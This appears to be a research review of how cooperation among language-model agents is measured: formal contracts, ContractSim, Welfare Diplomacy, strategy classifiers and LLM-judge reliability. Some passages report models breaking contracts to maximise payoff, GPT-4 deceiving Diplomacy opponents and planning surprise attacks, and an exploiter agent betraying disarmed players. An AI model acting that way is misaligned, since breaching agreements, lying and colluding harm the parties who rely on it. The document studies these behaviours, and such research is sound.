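Rescaled payoffs also depend on which outcomes are listed. If X and Y are the only plans, X is worth 1 to A and 0 to B after rescaling, Y is worth 0 to A and 1 to B, and the two plans tie. If someone then proposes plan Z, worth 4 to A and −7 to B before rescaling, B's scale runs from −7 to 3 even if everyone rejects Z. X is now worth 0.8 to B, so X totals 1.8 and Y totals 1. With a discrete action space, the designer can often work out the best and worst outcomes beforehand. When agents can propose anything, they can always propose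 something worse, so the experimenter has to choose where each scale ends.

Tewolde and colleagues chose different reference points, setting the payoff to 0 when everyone defects and 1 when everyone cooperates. A rejected proposal can't change these points, but experimenters have to know what universal cooperation would look like, which is much easier in a matrix game than in a free negotiation. Researchers can also multiply payoffs instead of adding them, as in Nash welfare. The choice of units then doesn't affect how outcomes are ranked, but researchers still have to choose a zero for each agent.

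### Formal contracts

Researchers can remove the uncertainty about side deals by writing them into the rules of the game. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) does this for Markov games. A contract θ is a function that gives each agent a payment, positive or negative, for every combination of state and joint action. The payments add up to zero, so a contract moves reward between agents without creating any. While the contract is in force, agent i's reward changes from Rᵢ(s, a) to Rᵢ(s, a) + θᵢ(s, a). A contract can also include a payment on signing.

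The two promises to pay 2 amount to a simple contract: if exactly one player defects, it pays the other 2. The program can apply this rule without interpreting any text. The game then runs as follows:

1. One agent, fixed by the rules, proposes a contract.
2. Every agent accepts or rejects it. A single rejection cancels the contract.
3. The agents play, with the contract's payments added if they all accepted. They may still choose any action.

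In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players expect 1 each if they reject the contract and 3 each if they accept it, so both have a reason to sign. If the proposer, A, adds a signing fee of 1.9, A ends with 4.9 and B with 1.1, which is still more than B would get by refusing.

Christoffersen and colleagues proved a general result about such games. Suppose all agents can observe the full state, and the contracts can specify any payments up to a sufficiently large limit. Then every subgame-perfect equilibrium produces the highest possible total reward. (Subgame-perfect means that no agent could gain by changing its policy from any point in the game, including points that play never reaches. This rules out threats that an agent would not carry out.)

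The proof relies on the proposer's self-interest, because the proposer gains most by making the total payoff as large as possible. The other agents will reject any contract that leaves them worse off than playing without one, so the proposer can keep at most the highest possible total minus what the others would get without a contract. In the example, that is 6 − 1 = 5. To reach this limit, the proposer needs everyone to follow the best joint policy, which it can ensure with a contract that heavily fines any departure. The others are then indifferent between signing and refusing, but they can't refuse in equilibrium. If they did, the proposer would want to offer them slightly more, and it would have no best offer because it could always add a smaller amount.

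This also means that the proposer takes the whole gain. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest limiting the size of the payments where fairness matters, though this may reduce the total reward. Letting several agents propose doesn't solve the problem, because the theorem may then no longer hold. An agent might steer the game towards a state where it would do well without a contract, so that it could demand more when another agent proposes one. The theorem also adds up rewards, so it assumes that they can be compared and transferred between agents. The sum includes only the agents in the game, so if two shops used the same kind of contract to fix prices, it would leave out their customers' losses.

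### Testing formal contracts

Christoffersen and colleagues trained groups of two, four and eight agents on five games. In each game, the agents negotiated over a single number. In Cleanup, they could agree on a payment of up to 0.2 for each piece of waste an agent removed, with the other agents contributing equally. In Harvest, an agent that ate an apple with fewer than four other apples nearby had to pay the rest of the group. In a driving game, an ambulance stuck behind slower cars lost 100 points per time step, while each car lost 1. The ambulance could offer to pay the cars for staying behind it.

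Christoffersen and colleagues compared contracts with three alternatives: agents that each learned to maximise their own reward, agents that could also give reward away, and a single controller that chose everyone's actions to maximise the total. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, contracts led to full cooperation in all three group sizes. Ordinary training worked less well in Harvest and Cleanup, probably because agents had to judge contracts before they had learned how to play under them. The researchers therefore trained the agents under randomly chosen contracts before teaching them to propose and accept contracts. With this method, groups in the three more complex games did at least as well as the single controller, except in two-player Harvest, where the players had enough space to avoid each other.

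The single controller is an imperfect benchmark because it has to search a set of joint actions that grows exponentially with the number of agents. More importantly, the researchers had already decided what each contract could pay for, so the agents in Cleanup only had to find a good price for removing waste. They didn't have to discover that they should pay for it. Christoffersen and colleagues acknowledge that hand-built contracts are an obstacle to using the method in more realistic settings.

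### Contracts written by language agents

Language agents can write the terms of their own agreements. Tewolde and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on four social dilemmas in which agents chose moves from a list. Each agent proposed a contract that set payments for different actions, and the agents voted for one. The winning contract took effect if every player accepted it. On a scale from 0 (universal defection) to 1 (universal cooperation), the models averaged 0.80 with contracts and 0.07 without any mechanism to support cooperation.

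The average combines very different scores. Gemini 3 Flash, run without reasoning, scored 1.14, while GPT-4o scored 0.45. Because 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates, Gemini was gaining at the other players' expense. The models were also better at writing contracts for some games than for others. In the public goods game, 94% of their proposals made cooperating at least as good as any alternative, whatever the others did. In a game where one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns, most models' proposals did this only 50% to 67% of the time.

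Wyse and colleagues compared contracts in code with contracts in free text. In their game, players need chips of each other's colour to cross certain tiles. Reaching the goal earns 20 points, plus 5 for every chip left over. Players can make non-binding promises to spend chips on each other's later moves. Before the game, some pairs could also negotiate an enforceable contract about particular tiles. In the coded version, a judge model turned the agreement into a list of tiles and who would supply the chip for each. Once both players approved the list, the program enforced it. In the free-text version, the negotiation itself served as the contract, and the judge interpreted it at each turn.

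On boards where neither player could finish without the other, both reached the goal in 79% of games with a coded contract, 61% with no contract and 46% with a free-text contract. Players used about 2.6 covered tiles per game with either kind of contract, but each needed two chips from the other, so they usually had to make further trades. They proposed 1.4 of these trades per game with free-text contracts and 3.0 with coded ones. When they turned down a trade, they cited the existing contract as a reason 94% of the time with free-text contracts and 74% with coded ones.

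Wyse and colleagues conclude that the agents relied too heavily on their free-text contracts. The judge's accuracy suggests that enforcement errors weren't the main problem. But players with coded contracts had also seen and approved an explicit list of tiles, which might have helped just as much in plain English, so the experiment doesn't show that code itself made the difference. The six models were also fairly old or small, and most played each board only once.

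*Get It in Writing* predicts that the proposer will take the whole gain, but these agents often shared it. Even on boards where one player could finish alone and the other couldn't, 49% of the coded tile contracts gave both players the same number of tiles. Contracts about points were less equal, and the player that opened the negotiation got about 60% of the points even when neither player had a stronger position. The terms that agents can negotiate over may therefore affect how fairly they divide the gains.

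### What free-text contracts leave unsettled

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to calculate what a free-text contract is worth. In its test, ContractSim, a customer and a supplier negotiate deliveries over several weeks, while prices may change and goods may spoil. A language model translates the finished contract into formal conditions on payments and deliveries. A program then computes each side's expected payoff, assuming each complies as long as the other does. For this to work, the agents must state prices, quantities and payment dates explicitly. They can add other terms, but the translation supports only four kinds of contingency clause, such as a lower payment after a missed delivery.

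The three models tested, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, reached 159 agreements in 162 negotiations. When the researchers checked the translations by hand, they found no errors and no terms outside the supported range. But none of the contracts contained a contingency clause, so this was a poor test of how well the method handles unusual terms. About 15% of the signed contracts left someone worse off than having no deal, although formal contracting relies on agents to reject such contracts.

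ContractSim does not enforce contracts. To study breaches, the researchers gave the models 180 prepared contracts, told them to maximise their own payoff, and paired them with partners that complied unless the model broke the contract first. The models broke it in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate as a customer, usually withholding the last payment after receiving all the goods. When the researchers told the models not to breach first or said that they would deal with the partner again, the rates fell to between 3% and 13%. Payoffs calculated by assuming that both sides comply can therefore differ greatly from what the two sides receive.

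Gaps in contracts are a further problem. Sajja and colleagues distinguish contracts that leave several courses of action open from contracts that become impossible to fulfil in some circumstances. *Get It in Writing* avoids both by specifying a payment for every state and joint action. A free-text contract can't specify payments in advance for everything agents might do. A law article, *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), argues that language models are very good at reconstructing missing terms in contracts written by humans. It is less clear that this would apply to contracts between agents, which may lack the shared customs that help a reader guess what people meant.

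Suppose A promises B 20 berries a week "unless the harvest is poor", and B pays 10 in advance. A then harvests 15 berries and delivers none. The contract doesn't say how many berries make a poor harvest, or whether A should have delivered the 15 it had, so the interpreter's decision determines both the payoffs and whether A counts as a defector. If the interpreter decides that 15 is a poor harvest, A has honored the contract and can keep the payment. Otherwise, A has broken it and may owe B a refund.

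## How does Welfare Diplomacy measure cooperation while letting agents talk freely?

Payoffs in Welfare Diplomacy depend only on the players' military orders and the territory they hold, so they can be calculated without interpreting any agreement. If Austria promises to stay out of Serbia and then sends an army there, the program resolves the move as it would have without the promise. The players' messages are therefore cheap talk, while their orders come from a very large discrete action space.

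*Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) adapts the board game Diplomacy to test how well language agents cooperate.

### The standard game

Seven players each control a European power in the early twentieth century and move armies and fleets around a map with 34 supply centres. Each power starts with three or four centres, and the rest are neutral. Players give orders to their units in the Spring and Fall turns of each game year. In Winter, players who have gained centres may build units, and players who have lost centres must remove some. The first player to hold 18 centres wins.

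Players submit their orders in secret, and the game resolves them all at once. According to Every's *We Made Top AI Models Compete in a Game of Diplomacy* (2025), a unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring province, support another unit or, if it is a fleet, carry an army across the sea. Each unit has a strength of 1, and each valid support adds 1. If a Turkish army attacks an Austrian army in Serbia without help, the attack fails because the strengths are equal, but if a Russian army in a neighbouring province supports the attack, Turkey wins by 2 to 1. The game uses no dice, so the same orders always lead to the same result. Players have good reason to talk because they often need help from another player's units to advance.

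Standard Diplomacy is a poor test of cooperation among all the players because it is zero-sum. Only one player can win, so anything that improves one player's chances makes someone else's worse. Two players can help each other for a while, but only at the expense of the others. Mukobi and colleagues expected skilled players to put much of their effort into deceiving and undermining one another.

Changing how a draw is scored doesn't solve this. One popular website divides a fixed number of points among the surviving players, either equally or in proportion to the squares of their centre counts. Mukobi and colleagues also considered ending the game after a set number of years and scoring each player by, for example, the square root of its number of centres. The total score could then vary, and players would have less reason to risk what they held. But they could probably keep the peace by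 occupying the neutral centres and then standing still, which takes little cooperative skill.

### Welfare Points

Welfare Diplomacy makes three changes to the standard rules:

- After each Winter, every player receives Welfare Points equal to its number of supply centres minus its number of units.
- The game ends after a fixed number of years, however many centres anyone holds.
- Each player tries to maximise its own Welfare Points, and nobody wins.

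In Winter, players can disband as many units as they like, or build more until they have one for each centre. They never lose points they have already earned. Mukobi and colleagues considered letting players trade points but didn't, so players can't make the side payments discussed in the previous section. Players can still offer one another support, restraint or territory.

Suppose France starts 1901 with three centres and three units, and captures two neutral centres by the end of the Fall turn. In Winter it can choose between the following, among other options:

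| France's decision | Centres | Units | Welfare Points for 1901 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build two units | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Keep its three units | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Disband everything | 5 | 0 | 5 |

If France kept the same centres and units for ten years, these choices would earn it 0, 20 and 50 points. Each unit lowers its owner's score by a point a year, so all seven players can gain by disarming together.

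Disarming also makes an attack more tempting. Suppose everyone has disarmed and France holds five centres. In the Winter of the seventh year, France builds two units and earns 3 points instead of 5. The following year, those units take two undefended centres from Germany, and France disbands them. France earns 7 points instead of 5 in each of the last three years, so it gains 4 points overall while Germany loses 6.

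### An agreement to disarm

Players can deter such an attack if they are ready to rearm and punish it. Mukobi and colleagues proved this for a toy version of the game with at least six players. Each player has one home centre with one unit in it. Next to each home is a neutral centre, and all the neutral centres border one another. The players follow this plan:

1. In the first year, everyone occupies the neutral centre next to their home.
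2. They hold their positions until the Winter of year k, when they all disband.
3. They do nothing more unless somebody departs from the plan, in which case the others take that player's centres so that it gains nothing by departing.

If each player has two centres and one unit, and disarms in the Winter of year k, it earns 1 point a year before year k and 2 points a year from then on. Over T years, each player earns 2T − k + 1 points. In a ten-year game, players who disarm in the first Winter earn 20 points, while those who wait until the last Winter earn 11.

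The plan is an equilibrium for every k except T − 2. In a ten-year game, the exception is year 8. A player who keeps its unit that Winter and builds another can do slightly better than the rest:

| | Year 8 | Year 9 | Year 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disarms with the others | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Keeps two units and attacks | 0 | 3 | 4 | 7 |

The attacker takes two centres in year 9 and disbands one unit, then disbands the other in year 10. The other players could retake all its centres in year 11, but the game is over by then. If they had disarmed earlier, they would have had time to punish the attack. If they had disarmed later, the attacker wouldn't have had time to recover the points it gave up by arming.

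Players earn more if they disarm earlier, but early disarmament also requires more cooperation. If everyone plans to stay armed until the last Winter, a player might be tempted only to disarm early, and armed neighbours can easily punish that. If everyone disarms in the first year, punishing an attacker requires the other players to notice the attack, rebuild their units and coordinate a response. Players earn fewer points when they keep more units, so each may prefer to leave the punishment to others. Mukobi and colleagues acknowledge that the equilibria may not be subgame-perfect for this reason. The toy game therefore shows that a threat of punishment can sustain disarmament, but not that self-interested players would carry out the threat.

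Players may also disagree about who gets what. In another toy game, two players compete for one neutral centre. Whoever takes it can earn 20 points in ten years, while the other can earn only 10. If both keep trying to move in, neither gets it. Mukobi and colleagues expect similar disputes on the full map, for example among Austria, Russia, Turkey and Italy over the neutral centres in the Balkans. Agents then have to settle on one of several good agreements, each of which favours a different player.

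### Nash welfare

France's attack on Germany would hardly change the group's total score. Most of the points just move from one player to another, and the total falls by only 2 because keeping two units for one Winter forfeits 2 points. Mukobi and colleagues therefore used Nash welfare, the product of the players' payoffs. For n players, this is u₁ × u₂ × … × uₙ, where uᵢ is player i's average number of Welfare Points per year. Taking the nth root gives the root Nash welfare, which is on the same scale as a single player's payoff.

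Suppose three players average 4 points a year each. Their total is 12, and their root Nash welfare is the cube root of 64, which is 4. If one player averages 10 and the other two average 1 each, the total is still 12, but the root Nash welfare is the cube root of 10, or about 2.15. If any player earns nothing, the root Nash welfare is 0, however many points the others earn.

The highest score comes from dividing the centres as evenly as possible and disbanding every unit in the first Winter. With 34 centres and seven players, six players get five each and one gets four. The root Nash welfare is then (5⁶ × 4)^(1/7), or about 4.84. Mukobi and colleagues hard-coded this policy as an upper bound for the language models.

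Each player's zero point in Nash welfare is usually what it would get if negotiations broke down. Mukobi and colleagues used 0 points for everyone. This is simple, but a well-defended power might earn 2 points a year without any agreement. If an agreement raises that to 2.5, its payoff enters the product as 2.5, although the agreement adds only 0.5. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), which tests 15 models on two-player games, instead subtracts the lowest payoff each player can receive. In its versions of Chicken, mutual cooperation often has the same total payoff as an outcome where one player gives way, but Nash welfare ranks mutual cooperation higher.

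### Exploitability

A group can have high Nash welfare and still be easy to exploit. Exploitability measures how much a player or coalition can gain by departing from the policies everyone else follows. In an equilibrium, it is zero for each individual player.

Working out exploitability exactly would mean finding the best possible departure, which is impractical in such a large game. Mukobi and colleagues instead built an exploiter and measured how much players gained by switching to it. They estimated:

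E = max over C of { min over i in C of [ uᵢ(C exploits) − uᵢ(nobody exploits) ] }

Here C is one of the tested coalitions, each consisting of one or two players. Suppose Germany and Turkey both average 4 points a year when nobody exploits. If Germany alone exploits and averages 7, its gain is 3. If both exploit, with Germany averaging 6 and Turkey 4.5, they gain 2 and 0.5, and the pair's score is the smaller gain, 0.5. The formula uses the smaller gain because a coalition attracts both players only if both benefit. E is the highest score among the tested coalitions.

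Reporting both social welfare and exploitability makes sense because a group that never disarms is hard to exploit but earns few points. *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (2026) describes the same trade-off in much smaller games. In one example, allowing exploitability to rise from 0 to 0.1 raised social welfare from 0.4 to 1.

### How the models of 2023 played

Mukobi and colleagues tested GPT-4, its base version without chat training, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Claude Instant 1.2 and Llama 2 70B. In the main tests, seven copies of one model played a ten-year game with three rounds of messages per turn. Each condition had only five games, because most games used more than three million tokens of prompts. In every message round, each copy received the board state and its past and current messages, then wrote private reasoning, a list of orders and messages to the other players.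 Only the orders from each turn's last round took effect.

GPT-4 had the highest root Nash welfare and Claude Instant 1.2 the lowest. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 beat players that chose actions at random, but many of the other models only matched them or did worse. Larger models tended to score higher, although six models are too few to establish a trend.

A low score can reflect poor play rather than unwillingness to cooperate. None of the models captured as many centres as the hard-coded policy, so part of the shortfall came from poor expansion. Llama 2 captured no extra centres and seemed to alternate between disbanding units and rebuilding them. Mukobi and colleagues also computed a "basic proficiency" score, which averages the share of outputs the program could read, the share of orders that were legal and the share of centres that somebody owned. Most models scored well, but the score doesn't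 measure whether their legal orders were sensible. The paper is also inconsistent about the weaker models. An appendix describes them all as highly proficient, while the main text cites their lack of proficiency as a reason not to test whether cooperation improves with size.

GPT-4's games were peaceful. In all five, the players took neutral centres, soon began to disband units and never rearmed. They hardly ever tried to enter occupied territory, formed no alliances against anyone and bargained very little. In one game, Austria dropped its plan to take Bulgaria as soon as Turkey mentioned wanting it too. But when Mukobi and colleagues asked human Diplomacy players about the rules, they thought it extremely unlikely that all seven players would reach an early agreement and stick to it, and they expected betrayals near the end. None of them had played the variant, however, and it has no pool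 of experienced human players to compare the models with.

The prompt may explain some of this peacefulness. Agents read that they wouldn't always do well without a military, but that good relations might let them reduce their forces and earn more points. The word "welfare" might also have had an effect. Mukobi and colleagues wrote a version of the prompt in which the points are called "Oppression Points" and described as investment in controlling the population. But they ran their full set of prompt variations only on Claude Instant 1.2, which scored below random play in all of them, so it's hard to tell how much the wording influenced GPT-4.

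Agents also captured far fewer centres from one another in Welfare Diplomacy than in standard Diplomacy. This is expected, since players need 18 centres to win the standard game, but it shows that the agents responded to the change in incentives. In the standard game, GPT-4 told other players that its attacks were defensive, and one England player planned to "play along with Germany for now" while preparing a surprise attack. GPT-4 showed no such scheming in the Welfare Diplomacy games that the researchers examined.

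### A single attacker

The exploiter combined GPT-4 with a policy that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning to play standard Diplomacy without messages. It went through three stages:

1. It played as an ordinary GPT-4 agent until the other players had ten or fewer units between them or three years had passed, whichever came first.
2. It switched to the trained policy and attacked.
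3. Once an exploiter had captured more than ten centres, or two years remained, it switched back to GPT-4, disarmed and collected points.

Mukobi and colleagues had first tried prompting language models to exploit the others, but this was much less effective.

One exploiter was enough to gain at the expense of the other, peaceful players. With two exploiters, the measured exploitability was lower, although together they conquered more of the map. They had to share what they took, the formula uses only the less successful exploiter's result, and they weren't designed to work together. As in the Prisoner's Dilemma, everyone did worse when everyone attacked. Nash welfare was lower when all seven players used the exploiter policy than when all seven played as ordinary GPT-4 agents.

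The size of the gain is less certain. The researchers tested five single exploiters and five pairs against each model, with only one game per exploiter or pair. Taking the highest of five results favours a lucky game. But a better exploiter would probably have gained more, so a low score wouldn't prove that a group was safe. The measure also counts the exploiter's gain, not its victims' losses.

The agents' private reasoning suggests why they were such easy targets. In one game, Germany captured one of England's home centres. England had no units left, yet it still counted Germany among the powers that were "prioritizing welfare and upholding non-aggression pacts." When Germany built three more units, France had only one, and it sent Germany a message welcoming their continued peace. Austria noticed the aggression but disbanded its only unit anyway. In another game, Russia captured all of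 Turkey's centres, and Turkey concluded that its strategy of disbanding had been successful.

Mukobi and colleagues conclude that the agents lacked the ability to punish defectors, which the toy game's equilibrium requires. Their examples support this but don't show whether the agents trusted too readily or misread the board. Turkey's comment looks more like a misunderstanding of the game than a generous view of Russia.

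These results may not apply to newer models. Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models consistently defect in single-round social dilemmas, so they may be quicker to attack a disarmed neighbour and perhaps to expect an attack.

### Whether talking helps

Mukobi and colleagues also varied the number of message rounds. Nash welfare was significantly lower without messages and tended to rise as they added rounds. They suggest that communication improves cooperation, but each round also gave the model another chance to reason and revise its orders, which could explain part of the improvement.

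*How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae, 2026) used the game with a newer model, Gemma 4 31B, to study translation errors. Seven copies of the model played four-year games with five message rounds per turn, and each condition again had five games. Nash welfare was higher when the players could talk in English, German, French or Arabic than when they couldn't talk or when the messages were random. The comparison with random messages might have shown whether the gain came from the messages' content or from the extra rounds of reasoning. But Mohammed and colleagues describe that condition as using Mukobi and colleagues' random policy, which also chose its actions at random. If their players did the same, random orders could explain the lower welfare.

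In other games, four players wrote in English and three in another language, and a model translated the messages between them. Welfare stayed fairly stable, while failed orders and clashes between units varied more. In 46 cases, the translation turned "disarmament" into "armament". Games with more of these errors tended to have more clashes (a correlation of 0.34), but the errors had almost no correlation with Nash welfare (−0.03). These correlations, across 75 games, don't establish causation, but they suggest that players can misunderstand each other in ways that change their actions without much effect on the welfare score.

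Mohammed and colleagues did not test an exploiter, so their results don't show whether Gemma 4 would defend itself better than GPT-4 did.

### What the scores leave out

Nash welfare and exploitability depend only on the players' orders, not on their messages. Suppose Austria tells Turkey that it will disband its last army, but keeps it and never uses it. If Austria had instead said that it would keep the army, and all the orders had been the same, the scores would have been the same too. To find the lie, a researcher has to compare messages with orders, as others have done in standard Diplomacy, including with Meta's agent Cicero. Mukobi and colleagues acknowledge that a systematic analysis of messages and reasoning could reveal much more than their two measures.

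Self-play is another limitation. Seven copies of one model with nearly identical prompts may settle on the same plan without persuading anyone, which could be why GPT-4 negotiated so little. A model that cooperates well with copies of itself may do much worse with others, just as Claude Opus 5.5 stopped leaving apples to regrow in OpenHarvest once it was grouped with different models. The exploiter test adds a different kind of player, but only a hostile one. Mukobi and colleagues recommend testing agents with a wider range of partners, which would also show whether the agents can reach a deal with a partner who wants a different one.

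Nash welfare also cannot reliably distinguish cooperation from collusion. If six players conspire against the seventh and average 5.3 points a year each, while their victim averages 1, the root Nash welfare is about 4.18. In a peaceful game where all seven average 4 points, it is 4. The conspiracy scores higher because the victim is just one player in seven, and its payoff has to fall close to zero before it outweighs the others' gains. Mukobi and colleagues leave finding a measure that separates the two to future work. In this example, researchers could spot the problem by also reporting the lowest player's payoff and the number of centres that players took from one another.

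## How can free text be sorted into strategies?

Welfare Diplomacy's scores don't take the messages into account, so they don't show how players tried to get what they wanted. To find out, researchers have to sort behaviour into kinds. In a repeated game with two moves, they can compare a player's moves with well-known policies, usually called strategies. In a conversation, people may disagree about where one act ends and the next begins, which kinds of act there are, and what a speaker intended. Researchers can label the text after agents write it, or make the agents choose beforehand from a list of ways to write.

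### Matching moves to named strategies

Two of the best-known strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma are to always cooperate and to always defect. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Win-stay, lose-shift also cooperates first, then repeats its own last move if the other player cooperated and switches if the other player defected. Here is what each does against the same opponent (C for cooperate, D for defect):

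| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | C | D | D | C | C |
| Always cooperate | C | C | C | C | C |
| Always defect | D | D | D | D | D |
| Tit-for-tat | C | C | D | D | C |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | C | C | D | C | C |

Tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift differ only in round 4, so a single slip could make one look like the other. If the opponent had cooperated throughout, every strategy except "always defect" would have produced the same five moves.

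Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, trained classifiers to recognise these four strategies. They generated artificial games in which players followed one of the strategies, and added random errors to some of the data at a rate of 5%. A network that reads the moves in order identified the strategy correctly in about 94% of the noisy games. They then applied it to ten-round games between language models that couldn't talk to each other, and kept only the games where it gave one strategy a probability above 0.9 for each player.

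Win-stay, lose-shift was the most common label for Llama 3.1 405B (46.5%) and GPT-4o (34.1%), while "always cooperate" was the most common for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (31.7%). No label was clearly the most common for Mistral Large. The paper's conclusion that Llama often defaults to always defecting contradicts its own results.

These percentages are also hard to interpret because several strategies can fit the same short game, and Huynh and colleagues supplemented the classifier's labels with every label consistent with the moves under fixed rules. Ten rounds of mutual cooperation could therefore count towards three strategies at once, including win-stay, lose-shift, even though the player never had a loss to respond to. The labelling rule may also explain a second contradiction. The main results, which use the combined labels, link Vietnamese prompts to frequent defection, while an appendix that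 probably uses only the classifier's labels links them to unconditional cooperation.

The 94% accuracy also applies only to artificial players that followed one of the four strategies. The classifier has to choose among those four, so a high probability means that one strategy fits much better than the others, but it may still fit poorly. For example, a model that cooperates for eight rounds and then defects twice may get a confident label. Anyone who doubts a label can check it against the ten recorded moves.

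### A negotiation in free text

Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, studied a game that combines recorded moves with free conversation. Two agents share a supply of resources such as wood, stone and gold, and each has private projects that turn particular combinations of resources into points. In each of four rounds, each agent can send up to five messages, and then both submit their purchases at the same time. If their combined requests exceed the supply of any resource, both get nothing for that round. The messages are cheap talk, and a program computes the payoffs.

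The main experiment had 720 games, covering every pairing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash. Yao and colleagues used only scenarios that each model could solve alone when it had all the information, but pairs still often missed the best joint result. When their goals conflicted most, two copies of the same model reached it in an average of 33.0% of rounds if they could talk and 7.5% if they couldn't. When their goals were fully compatible, they reached it in 70.2% of rounds with talking and 39.7% without.

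Missing information explains only part of this. When Yao and colleagues showed GPT-5 mini and Qwen each other's projects from the start, the pair asked for too much in 8.1% of rounds, down from 12.3%. But they reached the best joint result no more often (50.0% of rounds, compared with 52.9% without that information). The researchers conclude that the agents' main difficulty was forming joint plans and sticking to them.

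All these figures come from recorded purchases, which the researchers also used to compute strategies. In this game, even "win-stay, lose-shift" needs a new definition. They counted a win-stay when a pair repeated its joint purchases after a round in which it hadn't asked for too much, and a lose-shift when it changed them after any round that fell short of the best result. A mediocre round therefore counts as both a win and a loss. The win-stay rate of 51.5% and the lose-shift rate of 84.3% describe pairs rather than individual agents and can't be compared with the percentages for Llama or GPT-4o.

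### Codebooks and judges

Yao and colleagues built a codebook, a list of labels with rules for when to apply each one, to find out what went wrong in the conversations. A language model first proposed names for patterns it found in the transcripts. The researchers merged these into candidate categories, and human reviewers reduced them to eight labels. An LLM judge, a language model instructed to apply the codebook, then labelled all 2,880 rounds.

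The label "agreement abandonment" applies when an agent publicly commits to something and then does otherwise without warning, so the codebook has to define what counts as a commitment. Its rules count "I'm leaning toward focusing on stone" but not "I might take wood". Another researcher could reasonably use a stricter rule and find fewer abandoned agreements in the same transcripts.

The codebook also defines the unit to be labeled. Yao and colleagues label whole rounds, so a round where an agent breaks its word twice counts the same as one where it does so once. In *Lies We Can See*, which uses a version of the game Among Us, Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026) label both single deceptive acts, such as inventing an alibi, and sequences of acts that serve a larger deception.

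Intentions are even harder to classify. Yao and colleagues found that some agents proposed a split, had it accepted, and then worked out their purchases from scratch without mentioning the split in their private reasoning. Other agents dropped a deal after noticing a more profitable option. Both count as agreement abandonment, although the first looks more like forgetting and the second more like defection.

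### Cohen's kappa

A judge needs checking against people, and simple agreement is a poor measure. If only 5% of rounds contain a threat, a judge that never reports one agrees with an accurate human 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Yao and colleagues compared their judges with human labels on 40 rounds from ten games. Humans labelled 17 rounds as "coordination withdrawal", which means retreating to a poor but safe choice, and Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled 8. The two sets of labels matched on 29 of the 40 rounds, or 72.5%. Random labelling at these rates would produce a shared yes on 0.425 × 0.2 = 8.5% of rounds and a shared no on 0.575 × 0.8 = 46%, so chance agreement is 54.5%. Kappa is therefore (0.725 − 0.545)/(1 − 0.545), or about 0.40.

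The published percentages and kappas also make it possible to work out how many rounds the human and the judge both marked:

| Label | Judge | Marked by human | Marked by judge | Marked by both | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination withdrawal | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17 | 8 | 7 | 0.40 |
| Coordination withdrawal | Claude Opus 4.6 | 17 | 19 | 15 | 0.70 |
| Misalignment recovery | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 19 | 4 | 0.12 |
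| Misalignment recovery | Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 16 | 5 | 0.30 |
| Misaligned mental models | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 | 15 | 11 | 0.53 |
| Agreement abandonment | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 9 | 6 | 0.63 |
| Threatening language | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.79 |

"Misaligned mental models" means the agents hold incompatible beliefs about the task, and "misalignment recovery" means they notice a misunderstanding and repair it. The judges labelled repairs far more often than the human did. Kappa is high for threats but is based on only two or three rounds. Opus also used a more specialised codebook, so its higher scores may not be due to the model.

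Perfect agreement is too much to expect, because people also disagree with each other. Two of Ahn and colleagues' team independently labelled 48 games using a codebook of 23 deceptive acts, and their kappa was 0.792. They also report a figure of 0.709 for agreement between humans and their LLM judge, but call it kappa in the introduction and Spearman's correlation (a measure of how similarly two sets of numbers are ranked) later on, so it is unclear how close the judge came to the level of agreement between humans.

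Kappa also can't reveal a bias built into the procedure. Yao and colleagues gave their judge the purchases and the outcome of each round along with the conversation. The judge reported agreement abandonment in 41.7% of rounds where the agents asked for too much and in 7.4% of rounds with the best result. Broken agreements probably did cause some of the failures, but a judge shown that a round failed may also be more likely to report a broken agreement. Yao and colleagues treat the labels as exploratory and base their main results on the purchases.

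### Correcting for a judge's errors

Even a fairly accurate judge can greatly overstate how common a behaviour is. Suppose agents defect in 100 of 1,000 rounds, and the judge catches 90% of the defections but wrongly flags 15% of the 900 cooperative rounds. It then reports 90 real defections and 135 false ones, so the reported rate is 22.5% instead of 10%, and most of the reported defections are cooperation.

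Medical statisticians have long had a correction for this problem, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend for LLM judges. Let s be the share of defections that the judge catches (its sensitivity) and c the share of cooperative rounds it clears (its specificity). The reported rate p and the true rate θ are related as follows:

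p = θs + (1 − θ)(1 − c)

θ = (p + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

In the example, θ = (0.225 + 0.85 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.075/0.75, which recovers the true 10%. The correction assumes that the judge does better than chance (s + c > 1), that the human labels are right, and that s and c are the same in the new transcripts as in the transcripts people checked.

The correction also requires good estimates of s and c. If the judge actually clears 80% of cooperative rounds instead of 85%, the same reported rate of 22.5% implies that only 3.6% of rounds were defections. Lee and colleagues calculate that a judge with s = 0.9 and c = 0.7 that reports a rate of 30% needs about 200 human-labelled examples for a confidence interval narrower than 10 percentage points.

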